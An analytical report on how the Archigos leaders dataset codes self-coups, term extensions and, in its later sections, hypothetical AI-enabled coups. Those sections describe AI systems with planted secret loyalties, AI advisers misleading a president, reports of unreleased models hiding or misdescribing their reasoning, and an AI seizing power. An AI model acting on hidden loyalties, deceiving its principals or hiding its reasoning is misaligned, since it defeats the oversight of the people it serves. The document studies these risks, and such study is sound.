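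In mixed systems, Goemans and colleagues code the president as the leader by default. One could reasonably choose Mechichi instead, because his allies in parliament had kept him in office for months against Saied's wishes. Soldiers obeyed Saied on 25 July, but this is weak evidence about who ruled Tunisia the day before, since soldiers obey the leader of any successful coup. Saied still seems the better choice, so the data would not record the end of Tunisia's decade of democracy.

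### South Korea, 2024–25

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law at about 10:30 pm on 3 December 2024. The decree banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's, and put the media under military control (Australian Institute of International Affairs, *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience*). Elite army units moved to occupy key institutions. GIGA (2025) calls this a self-coup and lists triggers including investigations of Yoon's wife, conspiracy theories about election fraud and the opposition's landslide victory earlier that year.

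Enough legislators reached the chamber to hold a vote. According to *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration*, they unanimously demanded an end to martial law just after 1 am, and Yoon said at about 4:30 am that he would lift it. OPB's *Lessons from South Korea's martial law crisis* (2025) attributes the failure partly to the army's reluctance to use force, which it links to memories of May 1980, when soldiers killed protesters in Gwangju.

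The political scientists John Chin and Joe Wright wrote in Asia Times in December 2024 that Yoon also seemed to have acted without first securing the support of his own party's leaders, a weakness that is very unusual in a self-coup. Eighteen of the party's 108 legislators joined the vote against him.

The National Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December 2024, and the Constitutional Court removed him on 4 April 2025. His exit is regular because the assembly and the court followed the constitution, even though his declaration of martial law had violated it. A strict coder might date his exit to December, when impeachment suspended his powers, and give separate rows to the officials who then acted as president, but the exit would still be regular.

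Yoon was back in jail by July 2025, so the code for his fate is imprisonment. He would then have the same codes as Park Geun-hye, who also went to jail after the same court removed her in 2017 over a corruption scandal. A researcher could not tell from these codes which president had sent troops into parliament. *Introducing Regular Turnover Details, 1960–2015* (Licht 2022) divides legal removals into finer categories. Categories like these could separate Yoon from a president who lost an election, but probably not from Park, because both lost office by the same procedure.

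Failed self-coups are more likely than successful ones to produce an exit soon afterwards. Chin and Wright found only one elected leader who stayed in office for more than a year after a failed self-coup, Joaquín Balaguer of the Dominican Republic, following the flawed election of 1994. In Peru, Congress removed President Pedro Castillo within hours when he tried to dissolve it in December 2022, so his row in a dataset of leaders would end that day. Fujimori had succeeded at much the same thing in 1992, and his row continued for another eight years.

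### Term limits and postponed elections

Many leaders outstay their terms without using soldiers. Zhu counts 110 attempts between 1945 and 2024 by leaders in 73 countries to extend their time in office. The most common method, with 46 cases, was to change the rules so that the leader could run again. Another 14 leaders tried to abolish term limits, nine delayed elections and nine had themselves declared leader for life.

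Leaders often combine or repeat these methods. Alexander Lukashenko, president of Belarus since 1994, removed the country's two-term limit in 2004. A 1994 amendment let Carlos Menem of Argentina win a second term, but in 1999 the Supreme Court rejected his argument that his first term should not count toward the limit. Zhu found that Latin American presidents who secured one extra term often failed to get another.

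Researchers disagree about whether an extension that a court approves should count. Chin and Wright leave such cases out, citing Evo Morales of Bolivia as an example. In a 2016 referendum, Bolivian voters refused to let Morales run again, but the constitutional court allowed it the next year. Zhu counts any extension that benefits the sitting leader, however legal it looks.

Both rules have drawbacks. Chin and Wright's rule depends on independent judges. In Burundi in 2015, a senior judge fled the country and said that the constitutional court had approved President Pierre Nkurunziza's third term under threat. Zhu's rule avoids that problem, but it puts Brazil's Fernando Henrique Cardoso on the same list as dictators. Congress passed an amendment that let him run for a second term, and he won a free election and left when the term ended.

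Postponed elections are also hard to judge. José Eduardo dos Santos became president of Angola in 1979 and left by a regular exit in 2017. Angola held a presidential election in 1992 and then no vote for the presidency for twenty years, so Zhu exaggerates when he writes that dos Santos suspended elections throughout his rule. Ukraine did not hold the presidential election due in 2024 because its law forbids elections under martial law, which it had imposed after Russia's invasion. Under Zhu's general rule, this would be an illegitimate extension, but his description of delayed elections covers only those without a legitimate justification. Leaving Ukraine out seems right.

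Researchers could find some overstays by comparing the dates in Archigos with each country's rules. The University of Rochester page has a separate file of election dates for 1919 to 2006, and according to the page, future versions will include information on term limits. With both, researchers could flag every leader who stayed past the date when they had to leave under the rules in force when they took power. This would identify Lukashenko, but it would flag Fujimori only from July 1995, three years after he closed Congress. It would miss Saied's seizure of power because he was less than two years into a five-year term.

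### What the self-coup datasets count

*Incumbent takeovers* (Baturo and Tolstrup 2023) uses the broadest concept, recording leaders who expanded their power in both democracies and autocracies. It combines 11 earlier datasets with original research. Its examples include Viktor Orbán in Hungary and Xi Jinping in China.

| Dataset | What counts | Period | Cases | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
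| Marshall and Marshall | A ruling executive subverts the constitution and imposes an autocratic regime | 1946–2018 | 39 | None, because failures do not count |
| Chin and Wright | An elected leader acts illegally against others in the regime to gain power or stay longer | 1945–2024 | 46 attempts | Over 80% |
| Zhu | A leader extends a term beyond its original limit | 1945–2024 | 110 attempts | 79% |
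| Baturo and Tolstrup | A leader expands his or her own power | 1918–2019 | 495 takeovers by 279 leaders | – |

Only Chin and Wright would count Yoon's martial law. He did not impose an autocratic regime or try to lengthen his term, and Baturo and Tolstrup's data end in 2019. Saied's closure of parliament in 2021 would not meet Zhu's definition either. But Zhu also treats any election the incumbent wins with more than 90% of the vote as rigged, so Saied's re-election in October 2024, with an official 90.7%, would qualify.

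Marshall and Marshall's list contains some odd entries. One is Charles de Gaulle's return to power in France in June 1958, which did not make France an autocracy in any ordinary sense. Two others involved a change of leader. In Bolivia in 1951, the president handed power to a general, and in Algeria in January 1992, a new ruling committee took over after President Chadli Bendjedid resigned. Anyone who added this list to a count of irregular exits could therefore count the same event twice.

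The datasets are also not fully independent, since 95 of Zhu's 110 cases appear among the candidate cases in Baturo and Tolstrup's data.

Success rates of about 80% are much higher than the roughly 50% for ordinary coups. Part of the gap may come from how researchers find cases. Zhu usually dates an extension by a visible step such as a legislative vote or a referendum. A president who quietly drops the idea of a third term before then may leave no record, while a failed military coup usually makes the news. But Chin and Wright get a similar rate with a definition that requires an observable illegal act, so incumbents probably do have an advantage. They already control the police, the budget and many appointments.

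The rates for particular methods are much less reliable. Zhu reports that every attempt to become leader for life succeeded, but describes President Sukarno's attempt in Indonesia as a failure. Refusing to accept an election defeat worked in one of four attempts, too few to support a general conclusion.

According to Chin and Wright, a third of self-coup attempts by elected leaders happened in the past decade. That is about 1.5 a year, compared with fewer than one every two years before. This increase is very roughly half as large as the recent fall in irregular exits, so counting only exits would overstate how much rarer illegal seizures of power have become. Some of the increase reflects a larger number of elected leaders who could attempt a self-coup, because there are more democracies than in 1950.

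### How long these leaders last

Zhu's 2024 thesis compares leaders who extended their terms with leaders who took power in coups. Those who extended their terms stayed for about 11 more years on average, and the coup leaders for about 5.7. After controlling for the economy, political violence and other factors, coup leaders had 2.23 times the hazard of being forced out. Leaders who retired, lost an election or died naturally do not count as forced out.

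The comparison favours leaders who extended their terms. Zhu measures a coup leader's survival from the day of the coup, but measures theirs from the date their original term would have ended. Xi Jinping abolished China's presidential term limit in 2018, but Zhu measures his survival from 2023. If Xi had fallen in 2020, he would not have entered the comparison. The leaders in this group had therefore already survived at least one full term and the reaction to their power grab.

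Zhu's six-month minimum excludes Mamadou Tandja of Niger, because soldiers overthrew him in February 2010, about two months after his original term ended. The minimum also excludes coup leaders who fell quickly, so it is unclear which group it favors more.

The 2025 version of Zhu's thesis found no clear effect of how leaders came to power, and Sudduth and Bell's results suggest that coup leaders vary too much for a single average to describe them well. Leaders who successfully extend their terms do seem to stay for a long time in many cases, but the evidence that the self-coup itself makes them safer than coup leaders is weak. Leaders strong enough to rewrite a constitution would probably have been hard to remove anyway.

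### An exit code or a separate record

Zhu gives a good reason to study coups and self-coups together. A coup removes the current leader, while a self-coup prevents the next one from taking over. Both can end a democracy, so a dataset that includes only coups gives a misleading picture of how democracies end.

Adding self-coups to the list of exits would still be a mistake. If coders ended Fujimori's row in April 1992 and started another, he would appear as two leaders, one lasting 1.7 years and the other 8.6. The average time in office would fall although nobody had lost power. Researchers also could not test whether a self-coup makes a leader more or less likely to be overthrown later, because the data would show the leader's time in power ending at the self-coup.

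A separate record of changes in power, linked to each leader's row, would avoid these problems. One version of Archigos has a row for each leader in each year, and a researcher could add a column for self-coups. Democratic Erosion's *DEED ACE Codebook v7* (2025) shows what a fuller record might look like. It logs events instead of exits, identifies who acted and against whom, and includes moves towards democracy, such as fairer elections. For self-coups, the record would need the date, the institution the leader attacked, the method (including any use of AI to replace officials or soldiers who might refuse orders) and whether the attempt succeeded.

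Gradual takeovers would need a start and an end date instead of a single date. Orbán's expansion of power in Hungary took years, and no single law marks when it happened. Baturo and Tolstrup therefore estimate the year each takeover began and how long it lasted.

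## How AI-enabled seizures of power would be coded

Alberto Fujimori was able to close Peru's Congress in 1992 because the army backed him, and Yoon Suk Yeol failed in South Korea partly because soldiers were reluctant to use force. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove the need for such support, which could let a small group or even one person take over a country, including an established democracy. Nobody has done this, so the codes below for AI scenarios are inferred from the published Archigos rules and are not official.

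### How AI could replace a plotter's supporters

Even dictators rely on soldiers who follow orders, officials who carry out policies and workers who keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could weaken this check:

- **Singular loyalty:** an officeholder replaces soldiers or officials with AI systems that obey only that person.
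- **Secret loyalty:** AI systems appear to serve an institution but covertly advance the interests of someone else, most likely an executive at the company that built them.
- **Exclusive access:** a few people have much stronger AI than everyone else, for example for planning, persuasion or hacking.

Loyal AI systems, hidden loyalties and exclusive access to strong AI can also lead to one another. The head of an AI company whose staff consists of loyal AI systems could order them to build hidden loyalties into the next generation without any employee knowing. A president with exclusive access to strong AI could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army.

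The argument concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts and runs in very large numbers. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates that the largest AI company will have computing power of about 10²³ operations per second by 2030, and that a human brain uses the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI were as efficient as a brain, the company could run between a million (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³) copies of a human-level worker. Even at the low end, one executive would have a workforce of a million.

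A plotter would not need to control most of the army. Davidson and colleagues note that ten soldiers carried out Ghana's coup in 1981, and that 60 overthrew the president of Dahomey in 1967. A small coup can succeed if everyone else thinks it already has and stays out of the way. In an August 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that 10% of an automated army might be enough if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

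### Objections and replies

Davidson acknowledged in the interview that a test invented five years later could expose an AI system's hidden loyalty if anyone had kept a copy of the system. He thinks this makes a takeover harder for a company than for a president, who can openly insist that the government's AI should obey the head of state. *AI-Enabled Coups* cites an experiment in which researchers trained a hidden objective into a model and asked several teams to find it. The teams with access to the model's training data succeeded, while the team that could only question the model failed. Discovery therefore depends heavily on what outsiders can examine, and a company planning a takeover would have a strong reason to withhold its training data.

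Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, objected that anyone who can build an AI that hides its loyalties should worry that it is also hiding goals of its own. Even if the head of a company were 95% sure that it wasn't, a 5% chance of handing the country to the AI may not appeal to someone who is already rich and powerful. Davidson replied that companies may release their systems widely despite the same doubt, in which case planting a loyalty might add little risk. He accepted that a plotter would probably have to push AI into the military faster than competitors did, and that a company worried about its AI's goals would hesitate to do so. Filan's objection is a good reason to expect cautious executives not to try, but it is unlikely to stop reckless ones.

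Rival companies could also use their own AI to detect or resist a plot. But Davidson and colleagues expect the number of leading developers to shrink, because costs are rising and governments may centralise development. AI that does AI research could also turn a small lead into a large one. They cite Davidson's forecast of a 40% chance that the first four months after AI research is fully automated will bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. They also mention reasons to expect more competition, such as the low cost of imitation and the theft of models, but consider these weaker.

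Military systems may be too complicated for one company to control in secret. Davidson expects an automated force to consist of hundreds of specialised AI systems running different equipment, with contractors and officers checking the designs. He called it a simplification to imagine robot soldiers replacing humans one for one. This complexity would be much less of an obstacle to a commander-in-chief whom the systems openly obey.

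A concentration of power also does not always lead to a takeover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who predicts lasting disempowerment has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it fail. Davidson and colleagues try to do this, but mostly through short illustrative stories, and they make no claim about how many people in a position to seize power would want to. Their argument shows that AI-enabled coups could become possible, but not how likely they are.

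Davidson and colleagues recommend independent audits, several competing suppliers of military AI, and rules against AI systems helping with coups. A leader determined to seize power might remove these safeguards, but Davidson and colleagues reply that a government cannot remove some of them alone, such as the terms on which companies supply AI to governments.

A dispute in 2026 shows the limits of relying on those terms. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the US military barred the AI company Anthropic because it refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. OpenAI and other companies took over its role. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a California judge ruled in August that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against the company. Four weeks later, a federal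 appeals court upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026). Although the government could not rewrite Anthropic's terms, it could switch to another supplier. A company's terms are therefore a much better safeguard if its main competitors insist on the same ones. The dispute also suggests that no single company yet has a monopoly that would make it irreplaceable.

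### Unreleased models

Evidence of exclusive access has grown since Davidson and colleagues wrote. In 2026 Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software weaknesses on its own, and judged it too dangerous to release publicly. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that Anthropic limited access to its own staff, a few customers and partners such as Apple and Google, which used the model to strengthen their defences. It argues that such models reduce the number of people needed to disrupt a state, and that one private company was deciding who could protect themselves.

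The post also predicts that competitors will quickly develop similar models. If they do, no company will have exclusive access for long, but more groups will be able to attempt an attack.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, describes a larger gap. In November, more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates said that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones. One of Anthropic's unreleased models had already helped a mathematician at the company prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Doing so would create the kind of unequal access that worries Davidson and colleagues.

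However, the same people said that these models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, which would make them risky tools for a plot. Some models hid their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it. Although this was unwanted behaviour rather than a planted loyalty, it suggests that auditors could have trouble finding a planted loyalty. Such a gap is also difficult to keep secret while a company still has many human employees, as the number of people who spoke to Mills shows.

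### Reported AI use in Venezuela and Iran

US forces reportedly used AI in both operations that removed a national leader in early 2026. The evidence for Venezuela is thin. In February the Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, through Anthropic's partnership with the data company Palantir. The article, which To Vima (2026) republished, relied on unnamed sources and did not say what Claude had done, though it noted that such tools can do anything from summarising documents to controlling drones. Anthropic would not say whether the military had used Claude, the Defense Department declined to comment, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

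The evidence for Iran is much better, because senior officials spoke on the record. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, said that AI tools were helping to sift large amounts of data in seconds. The next day the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, described how Palantir's Maven Smart System combined information from many sources, identified targets and suggested which unit should strike them. According to Klare, Maven had included Claude since late 2024. The combined system could list targets of a given type, such as senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance.

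The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

None of this shows that AI helped to kill Ali Khamenei. *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'* (Lopez, 2026), an official Pentagon article, attributes his death to the bombing campaign as a whole. Human officers were supposed to review every target, although critics feared they would start approving the software's suggestions automatically.

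The armed forces of other states removed Maduro and Khamenei, so both exits are coded as foreign-imposed even if AI chose the targets. The code would be in doubt only if nobody could tell which state had acted.

### Codes for the main scenarios

The table applies the Archigos rules to scenarios in which AI plays a larger role. Most of the domestic scenarios come from stories by Davidson and colleagues.

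| Scenario | Exit of the sitting leader | Who removed the leader |
|---|---|---|
| A president replaces officials and soldiers with loyal AI | None | – |
| A president uses military AI to disband the legislature | None | – |
| Officers use autonomous weapons against a president | Irregular | The military |
| The head of a government AI project uses robots to take over | Irregular | Other government actors |
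| A firm overthrows the government with its own machines | Irregular | Other |
| A firm secretly controls the president | Irregular, if anyone notices | Other |
| A firm lawfully acquires most of the economy | None at first | – |
| A foreign state's AI-run forces remove the leader | Foreign-imposed | Foreign force |
| A foreign state sponsors a coup by local officers | Irregular | The military, with foreign support |
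| A foreign state uses AI to sway an election | Regular | – |
| A foreign state controls the AI a government runs on | None | – |
| An AI system takes power for itself | Irregular, with no successor | Other |

### Presidents who rule through loyal AI

In two of Davidson and colleagues' stories, the president stays in office, so there is no exit to code. In one, a popular president orders AI systems throughout the executive branch to put presidential instructions first. Officials resign in protest, but a court lets the plan proceed. In the other, a president takes control of the army's AI systems, imposes martial law and disbands the legislature.

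A separate record of self-coups would include the president who disbanded the legislature, but perhaps not the one who replaced officials, because a self-coup has to be illegal. Davidson thinks current US law might allow military robots to obey the president alone, although he considers this contrary to the spirit of the constitution. Baturo and Tolstrup's wider category of incumbent takeovers would fit such a case better.

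Loyal AI could also make exit data misleading for decades afterwards. At the historical rate of about 4.6 irregular exits per 100 years of rule, a leader who could not lose power any other way would have a 60% chance of an irregular exit within 20 years. If loyal AI made coups and revolts impossible, that chance would fall to zero, and the leader's entry in the dataset might end only with a natural death. A researcher who looked only at exits would conclude that the country had become more stable.

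The result is different if the person who uses AI to take control was not already the effective leader. If a ceremonial president used loyal AI to push aside a prime minister who had been running the country, the prime minister's exit would be irregular and the president would get a new row.

### Officers, officials and takeovers by one person

If officers overthrew a president with autonomous weapons, the exit would be coded as irregular and, in more detail, as removal by the military, just as if they had used soldiers. The same codes would apply in a story in which a few officers take over the army's AI advice system and use it to convince everyone else that the coup has already succeeded.

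A coup by one person is harder to code, because Archigos has a separate code for assassination by an unsupported individual. That code suits cases like the killing of Hendrik Verwoerd, whose assassin had no means of replacing him as prime minister. An officer who commanded an automated unit might also have no human supporters, but could kill a president and take power the same day. The assassination code would literally fit this case, but researchers who study coups often drop cases with that code and would then miss the takeover. The military code is better, because the officer would have used the army's weapons and command system.

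In another story, a scientist called Nathan Reeves runs a centralised AI project for the US government. He secretly makes the military's AI systems loyal to himself, surrounds the White House with robots and declares himself head of state. Because Reeves works for the government, the best detailed code is removal by other government actors. If he ran a private company and did the same thing, the detailed code would be "other". Future AI projects may mix public and private control, for example if a company works under government direction, and coders would then have to decide whether Reeves counted as a government actor. The main code is irregular in either case.

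### Firms that seize or control a state

Davidson and colleagues also imagine a company that automates its own research and builds a huge industrial base. When the government tries to break up the company, its chief executive overpowers the government with an army of small drones and announces that he is in charge. Both the president's exit and the chief executive's entry are irregular. The detailed code is the residual one, because a company is neither a rebel movement nor part of the state. Some coders might prefer the rebel code because the company is a domestic armed group fighting the government. That would be defensible, but it would put a corporate takeover in the same category as Kabila's rebellion in Zaire.

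Precedents are scarce. Davidson mentioned the American fruit companies in Central America and said he couldn't think offhand of any coups by mercenaries. Bob Denard's overthrow of the president of Comoros in 1978 was such a coup, and it also fits only the residual code.

A company might instead leave the president in office and control what the president does. Under the effective-leader rule, whoever gives the orders would then count as the country's ruler, as Trujillo did while other men held the Dominican presidency. Coders would have to name a person, presumably the company's chief executive, because a company cannot have its own row in the dataset. They would end the president's row when the company gained control and code the exit as irregular, because no rule lets a company take over a president's powers.

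Coders should not treat every influential AI company as a ruler. If a president accepts 99% of an AI system's recommendations, the company that supplies it may control the president, or the advice may just be good. Disagreements between the two are better evidence. If the president orders something the company opposes and the government's AI systems refuse to carry it out, the company is in charge.

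An open refusal of this kind might never happen. An AI adviser secretly loyal to the company could withhold information or give misleading advice so that the president never thought of giving an order the company disliked, in which case even the president might not know who was ruling.

Suppose a company gains control of a president in 2031, the president loses an election in 2033, and the new president uses the same AI systems. Coders would record one regular exit, in 2033. If investigators discovered the systems' hidden loyalty in 2040, coders would have to replace that exit with an irregular one in 2031, when the president stopped being the effective leader. They would also have to add a row for the company's chief executive. Studies that used the data before the correction would have wrongly counted a peaceful transfer of power in 2033.

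Davidson and colleagues briefly consider a company that, without breaking any law, grows faster than the rest of the economy for years, buys most of the country's resources and becomes the de facto government. Presidents might still win and lose elections, and their exits would all be coded as regular.

If coders decided that the company's head had become the effective leader, they would have to code how the last president lost power. "Irregular" seems wrong because the company broke no rules, but "regular" doesn't fit well either, because no rule provides for a company to replace a president. It seems best to keep coding the elected presidents as the effective leaders until there is good evidence that they can no longer get their orders carried out. A company's economic power alone isn't enough, because governments can tax, regulate and break up very large companies.

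### Foreign powers

A foreign state that removes a leader with AI-controlled aircraft causes a foreign-imposed exit, just as it would with human pilots. The coding is harder if the foreign state takes over the target country's own military robots and uses them against its president. Foreign-imposed is the better code if no local person took part, because the foreign state removed the president directly, even though the robots belong to domestic forces. Goemans and colleagues code the overthrow of Mosaddeq as irregular because Iranian soldiers carried it out, but that case differs because the soldiers could have refused.

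Coders might not be able to apply that code for years. At first they would see only a country's own weapons attacking its government, which would look like a military coup. They would need secret evidence of who gave the orders, which the foreign-removal rule usually doesn't require.

If local officers carry out a coup with a foreign government's AI, the exit is irregular. The detailed code is removal by the military with foreign support if the foreign government supplied the AI for the coup. Officers who used a commercial system that anyone could buy would not have had meaningful foreign support.

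A foreign government might also use AI to flood a country with persuasive messages before an election. If the president loses and leaves office, the exit is regular. The winner's entry is also regular, because the entry rule excludes indirect influence.

Removing a president by hacking the vote count, unlike doing so by persuading voters, arguably breaks the country's electoral rules, even if the president believes the result and leaves. Coders would probably record a regular exit at first, but could defend changing it to irregular if a court later confirmed the fraud.

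Control over the systems a government depends on does not by itself cause an exit. A foreign state might be able to switch off the AI that runs another country's tax offices, hospitals and air defences, which would give it great influence, but the country's leader would still be in power. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* suggests that a state is not fully sovereign if it cannot defend its digital infrastructure without an American company's AI. That may be true, but Archigos uses a fixed list of independent states and does not measure degrees of independence.

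Suppose the foreign state threatened to switch everything off unless the prime minister resigned. If the prime minister could have refused and stayed in office, despite great harm to the country, the resignation would be coded as regular, like one made under pressure from sanctions. If the shutdown itself would have ended the government's ability to rule, foreign-imposed would be the better code.

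### An AI that rules for itself

Archigos defines the effective leader as a person, so an AI system that took power for its own purposes could not be listed as one. The last human leader's exit would be coded as irregular, with "other" as the detailed code, and the country would then have no leader in the data.

An AI takeover could follow a human coup. Davidson and colleagues warn that a plotter might use AI systems that only seem loyal and could later take power themselves. The overthrown president and the plotter would then each have an irregular exit, but only the president would have a recorded successor. The paired test would show a change of ruling group when the plotter took over, but not the much larger change that followed, because the AI would have no entry to code.

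Giving the AI a row would create other problems. Archigos records each leader's date of birth, gender and fate after losing office, which make little sense for software. Coders would also have to decide whether a million copies of one system count as one ruler or a million. They could avoid these questions by instead adding a marker that no human ruled the country after a certain date, which would also keep researchers from mistaking the gap for missing data.

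The AI might leave a human president in place as a figurehead. Coders would then face the same problem of evidence as with a company, and even if they discovered that the AI held power, they would have no human ruler to name. Most would probably keep listing the president as the leader, and the data would show nothing unusual.

### Do the codes still work?

There is a good case that the codes will hold up, because they have never depended on the weapons or technology used to remove a leader. Archigos applies the same four kinds of exit across 140 years in which armies acquired machine guns, tanks, aircraft and computers. Coders ask whether a leader lost power, whether the removal followed the rules and whether another state carried it out. They could answer these questions in much the same way as before for an open takeover by officers, a company or a foreign army.

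AI could make exits harder to code by hiding who acted. In 1953 it was obvious that Iranian soldiers had removed Mosaddeq, but observers who saw a tank with no crew could tell only who owned it. If unidentified drones killed a president, the killers could be local officers, a company or a foreign state. The exit would be irregular in the first two cases and foreign-imposed in the third. Coders who could not find out who was responsible would have to record the exit as unknown, which they have hardly ever had to do so far.

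Secret operations have often come to light because some of the many people involved talked or kept papers. A plot that relied on AI would have fewer witnesses. It might leave better records if AI companies logged how people use their systems, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, because a complete log would be more reliable than an old conspirator's memory. But a plotter who controlled the systems might be able to delete the logs.

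The main codes should work well for open seizures of power, but the detailed codes will be less reliable, and the data could miss hidden control entirely. Archigos had trouble with hidden control even before AI, but coders could find out that Trujillo was in charge of the Dominican Republic because everyone important there knew it. If a company ruled through secretly loyal AI, perhaps only one person would know.

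Other classifications of these scenarios would record some of what Archigos leaves out. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) classifies cases of AI-driven power concentration by whether someone intended the outcome, whether they had the authority to use AI for that purpose, and whether a human approved the decisive action. These criteria would distinguish a president who disbands the legislature from one who lawfully automates the civil service, although neither causes an exit.

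These questions would be harder to answer than the Archigos ones, however. The intentions of a company's executives would often be as difficult to establish as an assassin's motives. It may be easier to establish whether a human approved the decisive action, because system logs might show it. Researchers could record the answer in a column next to the existing exit codes, with "unknown" as an option.
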